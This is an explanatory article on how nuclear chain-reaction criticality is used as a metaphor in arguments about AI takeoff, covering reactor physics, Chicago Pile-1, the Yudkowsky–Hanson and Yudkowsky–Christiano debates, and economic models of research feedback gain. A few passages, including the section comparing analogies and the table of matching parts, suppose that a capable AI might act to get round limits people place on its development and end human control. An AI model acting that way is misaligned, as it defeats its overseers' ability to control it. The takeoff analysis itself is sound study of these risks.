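# Criticality metaphors in arguments about AI takeoff

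## Nuclear criticality and AI takeoff explained

Criticality is the state in which a nuclear chain reaction exactly sustains itself, with each neutron leading on average to one successor. Writers on artificial intelligence borrow the idea to describe research in which AI systems help produce better AI systems. They argue that if each round of improvement sets off a larger one, a small change in the technology could make gradual progress very fast. Their model is the nuclear pile, an early form of reactor, in which adding a little uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

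A recent example is *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of AI far more capable than people. The supplement notes that a nuclear chain reaction follows the same physics on both sides of the critical threshold, and it uses "threshold effect" to mean a large change in outcome from a little more of the same ingredient. It suggests that AIs able to build smarter AIs could form a feedback loop with such a threshold. The strength of the comparison depends on how closely AI research resembles a pile of uranium, so the physics comes first.

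### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split and release energy and new neutrons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook* (1993), a training text for reactor staff, gives an average of 2.42 neutrons per fission. Each can split another nucleus, producing a chain reaction.

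Many of the new neutrons never cause a fission. Some leak out of the pile, and the graphite, metal fittings and uranium absorb others without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, accounts for these losses. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A pile is critical when k equals 1, subcritical when it is below 1 and supercritical when it is above 1.

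Physicists also use the term "critical point" for phase transitions, where it concerns the collective state of a material. Water's critical point, for example, is the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and steam disappears. Nuclear criticality instead concerns the balance between the neutrons a pile produces and those it loses.

Nothing in the pile changes abruptly when k passes 1, and individual fissions happen just as they did before. If 40 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 split another nucleus, k is 0.40 × 2.42, or about 0.97. If the share rises to 42 per cent, k becomes about 1.02. An engineer can make a change of that size by enlarging the pile, since a larger pile loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons through the surface, or by pulling out a strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons strongly.

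The difference is sharp because every generation multiplies the population by k again. If k stays constant, a pile that starts with N neutrons has N × kⁿ after n generations. This number shrinks towards zero if k is below 1 and grows without limit if k is above 1. Three piles that each start with 1,000 neutrons develop as follows.

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
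| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| 4 | 656 | 1,000 | 1,464 |
| 6 | 531 | 1,000 | 1,772 |
| 8 | 430 | 1,000 | 2,144 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |

After ten generations, the supercritical pile has about seven times as many neutrons as the subcritical one. After a hundred, the subcritical pile has on average less than one neutron left, and the supercritical pile has almost 14 million. The gap grows more slowly when k is closer to the threshold. With k at 0.99 and 1.01, the populations after ten generations are 904 and 1,105, which a crude instrument might not distinguish.

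The table also assumes that k stays constant while the population changes, which isn't true in real reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Energy handbook, in water-cooled reactors with lightly enriched fuel, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without fission, which lowers k as power rises. A reactor can therefore start out supercritical and then stop gaining power without anyone adjusting the controls.

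### A subcritical pile with a neutron source

The chain reaction in the pile with k of 0.9 dies out only because nothing else supplies neutrons. Real piles contain a neutron source, a material that emits neutrons whether or not a chain reaction is under way. Uranium is itself a weak source, because a few of its nuclei split spontaneously.

Suppose the source adds S neutrons in every generation. The pile then holds those S neutrons plus k times the number it held one generation earlier. If k is below 1, the population levels off at a number N where N = S + kN, so N = S/(1 − k). Reactor engineers call this subcritical multiplication. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a chapter of the same handbook, gives an example with a source of 100 neutrons per generation and a k of 0.6. The total rises from 100 to 160, then 196, 218 and 231, and reaches 247 by the eighth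 generation. Each increase is smaller than the last, and the total approaches 250.

The formula gives very different levels as k nears 1, again with a source of 100 neutrons per generation:

| k | Multiple of the source, 1/(1 − k) | Final level | Generations to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 230 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the final level by five, and the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. A pile just short of criticality can therefore hold a large neutron population, and small changes in k can alter that population greatly, even though every chain of fissions eventually dies out. Without the source, the population falls to zero.

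The two sides of the threshold are harder to tell apart in the last column of the table. When k is just below 1, the neutron count climbs for a long time before it flattens, so a short record of growth could mean that k is slightly below 1 or slightly above it. At exactly 1, a steady source adds the same number of neutrons in every generation and the population rises in a straight line. Above 1, the chain reaction soon outgrows the source, which then has little further effect.

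In AI research, the closest counterpart to the neutron source is the input from outside the feedback loop, mainly human researchers and newly purchased computing hardware. Even if AI tools multiplied those researchers' output tenfold, progress could still depend entirely on them, just as the pile with k of 0.9 depends on its source.

### Chicago Pile-1

The first pile to pass k = 1 stood in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. The physicist Enrico Fermi directed the work, part of the American wartime project to build an atomic bomb. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the pile contained more than six tons of uranium metal, 34 tons of uranium oxide, and almost 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons and so helps them split uranium.

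The team built the pile in layers and stopped at the 57th, about one layer past the critical size. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, estimated that an infinitely large pile with the same average composition would have a k of about 1.054. The actual pile lost neutrons through its surface, so its k was only about 1.0006 with every cadmium strip removed.

On 2 December 1942, George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod in stages while Fermi watched the neutron counters. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with people who were there, reports that at one stage after another the count rose and then levelled off, as the formula for a subcritical pile implies. Fermi had already worked out where the critical point lay from measurements taken as the pile grew. Before the final withdrawal, he announced that this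 time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". It did, and the run ended with the pile producing about half a watt.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the reaction during the run as doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is growth of about 16,000 times. Its value for k agrees with Fermi's report, but the doubling time fits less well. Fermi wrote that the intensity roughly doubled every minute with all the cadmium out. He also gave a relaxation time of about two minutes, which for a growing reaction is the time it takes to increase by a factor of 2.718. At that rate, the intensity would double about every 83 seconds. The two-minute figure may be a relaxation time mistaken for a doubling time, although a rod left partly inside the pile would also have slowed the growth.

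The length of the run is also uncertain. Both Department of Energy histories give 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53 in the afternoon, but a footnote in the 1982 history gives 3:36 as the officially accepted start, which would leave 17 minutes. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes of critical operation. Doubling every two minutes yields growth of 16,000 times over 28 minutes but only about 360 times over 17. The figure of 16,000 is therefore a fine illustration of compound growth but a poor historical measurement. The value of k and the growth on a scale of minutes come from Fermi's own report.

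Fermi's measurements also show how slowly the reaction changed near the threshold. At a k of 1.0006, a neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double. When one of the control rods was one centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. The reaction grew only if k was above 1, and it grew faster the further k rose above 1. Growth this close to the threshold was slow enough for people to control by hand, partly because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerge only after a delay. An operator could hold the intensity steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, and any one of the cadmium strips could shut the reaction down.

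### Takeoff, self-improvement and elasticity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would be called fast, and one lasting several decades would be called slow. The term does not imply a particular cause. In principle, a sudden abundance of computer chips or one very good idea from a human researcher could produce a fast takeoff.

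Recursive self-improvement is a claim about the cause, namely that AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI. A coding assistant that helps engineers finish its successor a month early is a modest example. People may still choose the research questions and do most of the work, and each round may bring a smaller gain than the last. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore shows that a feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. A nuclear pile with k of 0.3 also has a feedback loop, but one too weak to sustain a chain reaction.

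An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI's own research. Some economists reserve the term for growth that becomes infinite in finite time in a mathematical model. Suppose capability doubles in one year, then again in six months, then in three months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to two years, so the model has infinitely many doublings in that time. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so some assumption of the model has to fail before the two years are up. The model alone does not determine how far growth would get before then.

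Unlike in this model, the neutron population in a supercritical pile with a constant k doubles at equal intervals, so its percentage growth rate never changes and the population is finite at every date. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI is a stronger condition, because it requires progress whose growth rate keeps rising while all outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. Someone who calls AI research "supercritical" might mean either that improvement would continue without further outside help or that it would keep speeding up, so the word makes sense only if the speaker names the quantity that is supposed to exceed 1.

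Neutrons are identical, so one generation can be compared with the next by counting them. Research improvements have no common unit, so nobody can count how many one improvement leads to, and economists work in percentages instead. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged. If a laboratory hires one per cent more researchers and its output of useful results rises by 0.4 per cent, the elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.4. If that value held over a wide range, doubling the number of researchers would increase results by about 32 per cent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32).

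An elasticity of 1 means that output grows in proportion to the input, and a higher value means that it grows faster than the input. Elasticity only partly resembles k. A k of 0.4 means that ten neutrons leave four successors on average, whereas an elasticity of 0.4 relates percentage changes in two quantities that may be of different kinds, such as the number of researchers and the speed of a program. Elasticity can also vary with scale, because the hundredth researcher at a laboratory may add much less than the tenth.

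## How takeoff arguments use the chain reaction

Writers who compare AI research with a nuclear pile use the comparison to make three claims. First, a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, as when one more layer of uranium makes a reaction grow instead of dying out. Second, growth can sustain itself after outside help ends. Third, events can happen too fast for people to respond, because a chain reaction may multiply faster than anyone can push a control rod back in.

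These claims are independent. Money in a savings account sustains its own growth, but slowly and with no threshold. Chicago Pile-1 had a threshold and sustained its own reaction, but the reaction grew slowly enough for Fermi's team to control it by hand. An argument for a fast takeoff depends most on the claim about human response. A multiplication factor above 1 is not enough to establish that claim, because the speed of growth also depends on how far the factor exceeds 1 and how long a generation lasts.

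### Turing's ideas and Good's machines

The comparison is almost as old as the atomic pile. Turing (1950) used it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to answer an objection Ada Lovelace had raised a century earlier, when she wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing engine. She held that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Turing imagined a person "injecting" an idea into a machine, which responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He compared the idea to a neutron that enters a pile from outside. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile.

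Turing classified minds by whether an idea presented to them produces, on average, more or less than one idea in reply. He thought most human minds were subcritical, producing less than one. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical, and in these an idea might lead to a whole theory made up of secondary and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

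The passage does not discuss machines that build better machines. A supercritical mind in Turing's sense has many ideas, but those ideas need not improve its ability to produce more. Turing also acknowledged that the comparison belonged among "recitations tending to produce belief" and not among convincing arguments. He presented self-sustaining growth in thought as a possibility and gave no evidence that a machine would achieve it.

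I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, introduced the step to self-improvement in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned whether the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

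Good did not say how much better each machine would be, so his argument does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none ever reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some step in the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

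The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise that would fill the gap, the proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes as the key issue. The thesis is that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. On the scale above, each machine would score 10 more than its predecessor. The scores would rise without limit, but at a steady pace unless the machines also worked faster or the gains grew. Even with this premise added, Good's argument supports self-sustaining growth better than it supports growth too fast for people to manage.

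### Yudkowsky's three piles

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether an AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In a comment, Yudkowsky described his method as fitting curves to the history of optimisation so far, chiefly evolution and human science, and then asking what the same curves imply for an AI that uses its ideas to improve itself. He wrote that the answer is a curve that is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". In another essay that year, he argued that a gradual takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

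The same comment illustrates feedback with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at constant speed produces a straight line on a graph of distance against time. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the line becomes an exponential curve. Feedback changes the shape of growth here but creates no threshold, since any positive constant of proportionality gives an exponential. A threshold appears only when something works against the growth, as leakage and absorption do in a pile. The "flat or FOOM" argument about AI therefore needs an account of what holds improvement back.

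Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in 2013. He described the Chicago experiment at length, called k the "return on investment" for neutrons, and asked what the corresponding return would be for intelligence. An AI might reinvest its abilities in faster hardware or better algorithms, which would improve its abilities again. He sketched three outcomes and the argument that supporters of each might give.

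A return below 1 produces an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself might therefore get back only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908. When the AI adds that return to its original work and tries again, it gets about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

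A return slightly above 1 produces what he called "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though many clever people reinvest their discoveries in it. On this view, AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress in computer science. The disruption would be unprecedented but slow enough to give people some chance to react.

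The "intelligence explosion" needs a return well above 1 and quick reinvestment. People used agriculture, science and computers to produce more, but none of these inventions let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, and Yudkowsky presents the argument that its growth would therefore be much faster than anything in human history. In his scenario, the AI rewrites its own software or obtains far more computing power on existing servers, without first building new chip factories.

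Yudkowsky called such an AI "prompt critical", a term from reactor physics, where prompt neutrons are those released at the moment of fission. Delayed neutrons, about 0.6 per cent of the total, come from the further breakdown of the fragments. Chicago Pile-1 had a k of 1.0006 with all its neutrons but only 0.9946 with the prompt ones alone, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two piles with the same excess over 1 can therefore leave an operator very different amounts of time to react.

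Yudkowsky uses "critical" for a return slightly above 1 and "supercritical" for a prompt return far above 1, whereas a reactor engineer would call both supercritical. The difference matters when someone quotes him, because AI research could be supercritical in the engineer's sense and still produce only combustion. The 2013 paper allows for that middle case, which his 2008 phrase "flat or FOOM" nearly excluded.

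Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, and that Fermi's pile is a simple process on the way to a more complicated one. He uses it partly to make a point about prediction. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to know in advance when the neutron count would climb without levelling off, and nobody could have learned this by extrapolating from earlier counts. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the design of minds that well. He therefore bases his case for an intelligence explosion on evidence about returns to intelligence, such as the course of human evolution, and uses the pile only to show what kind of quantity to look for.

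### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the contrary case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", which he and Yudkowsky later discussed in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 per cent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

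Christiano's main reason is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than the best version and would have nearly as large an effect, so somebody will build and use the worse version first. Before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is "merely very powerful", and it will already have transformed much of the economy. He applied the same reasoning to feedback. An AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it, so he expected the speed-up to be visible while it was still moderate.

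Yudkowsky objected that even simple models of feedback don't behave this way. He wrote in the 2021 exchange that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He granted that weaker precursors usually exist but doubted that they matter, noting that an almost critical pile existed "one hour earlier" than the first critical one.

Those two factors lead to different results, but the difference takes a long time to become large. The table shows two piles that each start with 1,000 neutrons and have no other neutron source.

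| Generation | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | less than 1 | about 22 million |

When a generation lasts a fraction of a second, ten thousand generations pass quickly. If a generation of AI systems takes six months to develop, ten generations take five years, and by then the two populations differ by about 2 per cent. A thousand generations would take 500 years. Yudkowsky's example shows that a threshold can separate very different outcomes, but it supports a sudden takeoff only if the factor soon rises well above 1 or the generations become very short.

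The "one hour" has a similar weakness. It depended on how quickly people stacked graphite and uranium in Chicago, not on the physics of the threshold. A slower crew would have had an almost critical pile for weeks. Applying the hour to AI would require evidence about how quickly the gain in AI research rises from slightly below 1 to well above it.

Christiano can accept a threshold and still expect a slow takeoff. He has argued that the gain may pass 1 well before takeoff, while progress is accelerating but still slow by human standards. The pace of human-directed research would then be a good guide to how fast the acceleration starts. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about speed, and much less about whether AI progress could sustain itself.

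World output is an imperfect measure of that speed. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly ended human control, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems out of much of the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test if it made up only a small part of the economy until shortly before it became transformative.

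Suppose that AI accounts for 5 units of output, that this grows tenfold every year, and that the rest of the economy stays at 10,000 units. Total output in successive years is 10,005, then 10,050, 10,500, 15,000 and 60,000. It quadruples in the final year without having doubled over any earlier four-year interval. Christiano's test detects sudden change in the economy, which can come from steady change in the technology, as it does here.

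Yudkowsky and Soares have since relied less on the comparison. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they consider a fast takeoff fairly likely but write that their main argument does not require one. They hold that AI would be deadly once it far surpassed people at predicting and steering events, however quickly it got there. Thresholds matter to them because nobody knows where they are, so a government that waits for AI to become slightly better than people at everything may have very little time left. This warning requires only that an abrupt effect be a serious possibility.

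### When a comparison counts as an argument

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of two things being compared into those they share, those they do not share, and those whose status nobody yet knows. In one of her examples, gas molecules and billiard balls both move and collide, but only the balls have colours. The unknown features make an analogy useful in science because they suggest what to investigate next.

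In both AI research and a nuclear pile, output returns as input, and both also receive a supply from outside. Unlike neutrons, however, research improvements differ from one another. Yudkowsky also points out that uranium bricks will not push a cadmium rod back out, whereas a capable AI might work around an obstacle that people put in its way. This makes the pile a poor guide to control and suggests that AI could be harder to stop than uranium. The size of the gain in AI research is unknown, as is whether it stays constant while AI improves.

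Even a long list of similarities between two cases cannot establish whether they share other features. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a stricter test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The person making the argument must state the relation that produces the effect in the familiar case. There must also be some reason to think the same kind of relation could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would prevent this. In a pile, that relation is multiplication by k, which in the simplest description does not depend on the number of neutrons. A takeoff argument passes Bartha's test if its author can show that improvements in AI lead to further improvements in a comparable way.

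Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated much the same question in November 2008. Hanson compared self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a small team of AIs should escape that limit. In terms of the pile analogy, Engelbart's feedback loop had a low gain, meaning that each improvement to the tools led to little further improvement.

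Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" defended this way of reasoning. An abstraction keeps some details and drops others, and its value depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask with the same texture and colours are alike as wall decorations, but that likeness doesn't help anyone estimate how much effort it takes to carry the hammer. Calculating the energy a blow delivers requires the hammer's length, head mass and recoil. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson recommended abstractions that thousands of researchers had tested over decades of work on innovation and economic growth.

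Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?", where he called the Engelbart comparison "flabbergasting" and asked how anyone decides which things to group together. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that it killed other people who drank it, or by knowing that its poison, coniine, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method works even for someone who has never seen a poisoning. Yudkowsky thought that nothing in history closely resembled a self-improving AI, so he trusted only reasoning from underlying mechanisms.

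Hanson and Yudkowsky both wanted the relation that produces the effect, not just a resemblance. Hanson's growth models had been tested against real economies, but nobody in those economies could redesign the workers' brains. Yudkowsky's account centered on that difference, but he had no measured curve to support it. By 2013, he thought that describing an AI's reinvested growth was more like an economics problem than a physics problem. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues used economic tools like Hanson's to study Yudkowsky's question. They started from a standard model of innovation and added a loop in which better AI speeds up research.

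### Weapons, fire and uranium

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes two kinds of sudden change in nuclear history. The takeoff comparison concerns only one of them. One was a jump in explosives technology. As late as 1940, no explosive was twice as powerful as TNT. Five years later the strongest was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 the figure had reached 5 million. The other change happens inside a single pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as people add material.

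The jump in weapons came from a new source of energy. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but these were chemical, and Grace notes that no natural source lay between chemical and nuclear energy. She sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI. She also argues that the need for a critical mass, which rules out small, weak nuclear bombs, is not needed to explain the jump. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, that would have amounted to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

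Bartha's test leads to the same conclusion. The jump in weapons came from a switch to a far more energetic reaction, and nobody has shown that AI research contains an equivalent. A pile's reaction is sudden because of multiplication, which might carry over to AI research. Grace's objection therefore does not refute the pile comparison, but it does mean that the history of the bomb cannot support it. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky listed fission weapons among historical examples of sudden progress, and Christiano has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his own argument. Both statements concern the technology, so neither is evidence about feedback loops. Crossing the threshold in Chicago did not itself produce a weapon, and the first bomb came more than two years later.

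A reader of the 2021 exchange objected to the comparison with a nuclear pile. In a pile, the amount of fissile material sets k, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. The number of neutrons does not affect whether the pile is supercritical. In the simplest models of recursive self-improvement, a single quantity, intelligence, both grows and determines how fast it grows. The reader suggested that fire might be a better comparison, since a fire produces the heat it needs to keep burning.

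Fire and uranium suggest different thresholds for self-sustaining AI improvement. A match may fail to light a damp log that would burn well in a hot fire. If AI research is similar, AI must reach a certain level of ability before its improvements can keep going. In a supercritical pile, however, a single stray neutron can start a growing reaction. On that comparison, the threshold depends on the conditions of research, and a fairly modest AI could pass it under favourable ones. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a mathematical model of the second sort, in which the threshold need not lie at any particular level of capability. Progress in that model can be fast below the threshold and unremarkable for a while above it.

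The objection holds against anyone who applies a constant k directly to AI, because better AI may change the gain. The gain might rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as the easy improvements run out. The objection is weaker against models with more parts. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power for training separately from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less of that computing power to reach a given capability level. People can add computing power from outside, much as Fermi's team added uranium. Even in a working reactor, k is not fully separate from power, because it can fall as rising power heats the fuel.

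### Matching the parts

Early versions of the comparison had no counterpart for some parts of a pile, and recent models have supplied several. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "generation time", a term from chain reactions, population growth and the spread of disease, for the length of one round of AI feedback. Burtsev adds the share of each gain that survives the development process, the growing difficulty of research, and the passage of improvements between laboratories. The table lists each proposed match and a difference that could weaken it.

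| Part of a pile | Proposed counterpart in AI research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron | An idea, for Turing; an improvement to AI, in later versions | Neutrons are identical, while improvements vary in size and kind |
| Uranium | Computing hardware | Better algorithms get more from the same hardware |
| Multiplication factor, k | The return on reinvested intelligence, for Yudkowsky; the strength of feedback relative to rising difficulty, for Burtsev | Better AI may change the value |
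| Neutron source | Human researchers and newly purchased hardware | Income from AI can pay for more of both |
| Leakage and absorption | Gains that fail testing or never reach the next AI system | Developers can reorganise their work to lose fewer gains |
| Generation time | The time for one round of feedback | Different loops run at very different speeds, and some take months or years |
| Delayed neutrons | Slow steps, such as building chip factories | An AI may find improvements that avoid the slow steps |
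| Fall in k as fuel heats up | Research that becomes harder as AI advances | A scientific breakthrough can make progress easier again |
| Cadmium rods | Limits that people place on AI development | A capable AI might act to get round them |
| Neutrons that pass between neighbouring piles | Improvements that spread between laboratories | Companies can keep improvements secret |

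## Feedback gain and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Economists derive a counterpart of k for AI research by modeling how fast research produces better algorithms and letting those algorithms add to the research. This number must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating while outside inputs stay fixed. However, AI progress in these models behaves differently from a pile of uranium both above and below 1.

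### From research effort to better algorithms

The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Applied to AI, it concerns algorithmic efficiency, A. This doubles when developers need only half as much training compute, the computing work that goes into creating a model, to reach the same level of capability. The equation is:

rate of improvement of A = δ × E^λ × A^φ

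Here E is research effort, meaning the combined work of researchers and the computers they use. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to effort. Economists usually take it to be 1 or less, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate of improvement by only 41 per cent.

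The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, for instance by providing better tools, and negative if they mostly use up the easy discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

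Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, δ × E^λ / A^(1−φ). Jones took φ to be below 1, so with a team of constant size, the growth rate falls as A rises. If φ is 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 43 per cent.

Steady growth in A therefore requires growing effort. Suppose effort rises by the same percentage every year. The growth rate of A then settles at the level where E^λ and A^(1−φ) rise equally fast, so that their ratio stays constant. At that point:

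growth rate of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of effort

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, r. When research effort grows at a constant rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If effort doubles every year and r is 0.7, A doubles 0.7 times a year, or grows by about 62 per cent annually.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data because it is a ratio of two growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional test is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. If it has, r is above 1. Estimates of r for AI software fall both above and below 1.

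### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If an algorithm needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this assumption into the Jones equation, which becomes:

rate of improvement of A = constant × A^(λ+φ)

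Dividing by A again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more effort, and divides it by 2^(1−φ), because further progress is harder. Growth accelerates if the first factor is larger than the second, which happens when λ + φ > 1, or equivalently when r > 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) derives the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. In the simplest version of the model, this ratio is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). If λ is 1, each doubling takes about 0.85 times as long as the last when r is 1.3, and about 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7. The table shows the result in years if the first doubling takes one year.

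| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3rd | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 5th | 3.28 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 10th | 14.5 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| First ten together | 53.5 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. They take ten times as long when r is 0.7 as when it is 1.3, even though research starts at the same speed. If r is 1.3 but λ is only 0.5, each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but more gently.

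AI feeds back into its own improvement in every column of the table, including the one where progress slows. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes the same point with a production system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. If doubling the inputs to 400 units doubles the output to 40, growth stays at 1 per cent, but if the output rises to 80, growth rises to 2 per cent. Output is reinvested in both cases, but growth accelerates only when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

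### The feedback gain

Research effort need not rise in proportion to A. While people still do part of the work, an algorithm that is 1 per cent better may raise total effort by much less than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore follow the feedback step by step. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if:

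return to research × elasticity of effort with respect to capability × elasticity of capability with respect to A > 1

The product on the left is the feedback gain, G. The elasticities multiply because each one applies to the percentage change produced by the step before. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.25 per cent. The original gain then raises effort by 0.5 per cent. If r is 1.25, G is 1.25 × 0.5, or 0.625.

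G does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. On a different scale, the same gain in efficiency might count as a 4 per cent rise in capability, but each 1 per cent rise would then add only 0.125 per cent to effort, and G would still be 0.625. Researchers can therefore use G even though they have no agreed unit of AI capability.

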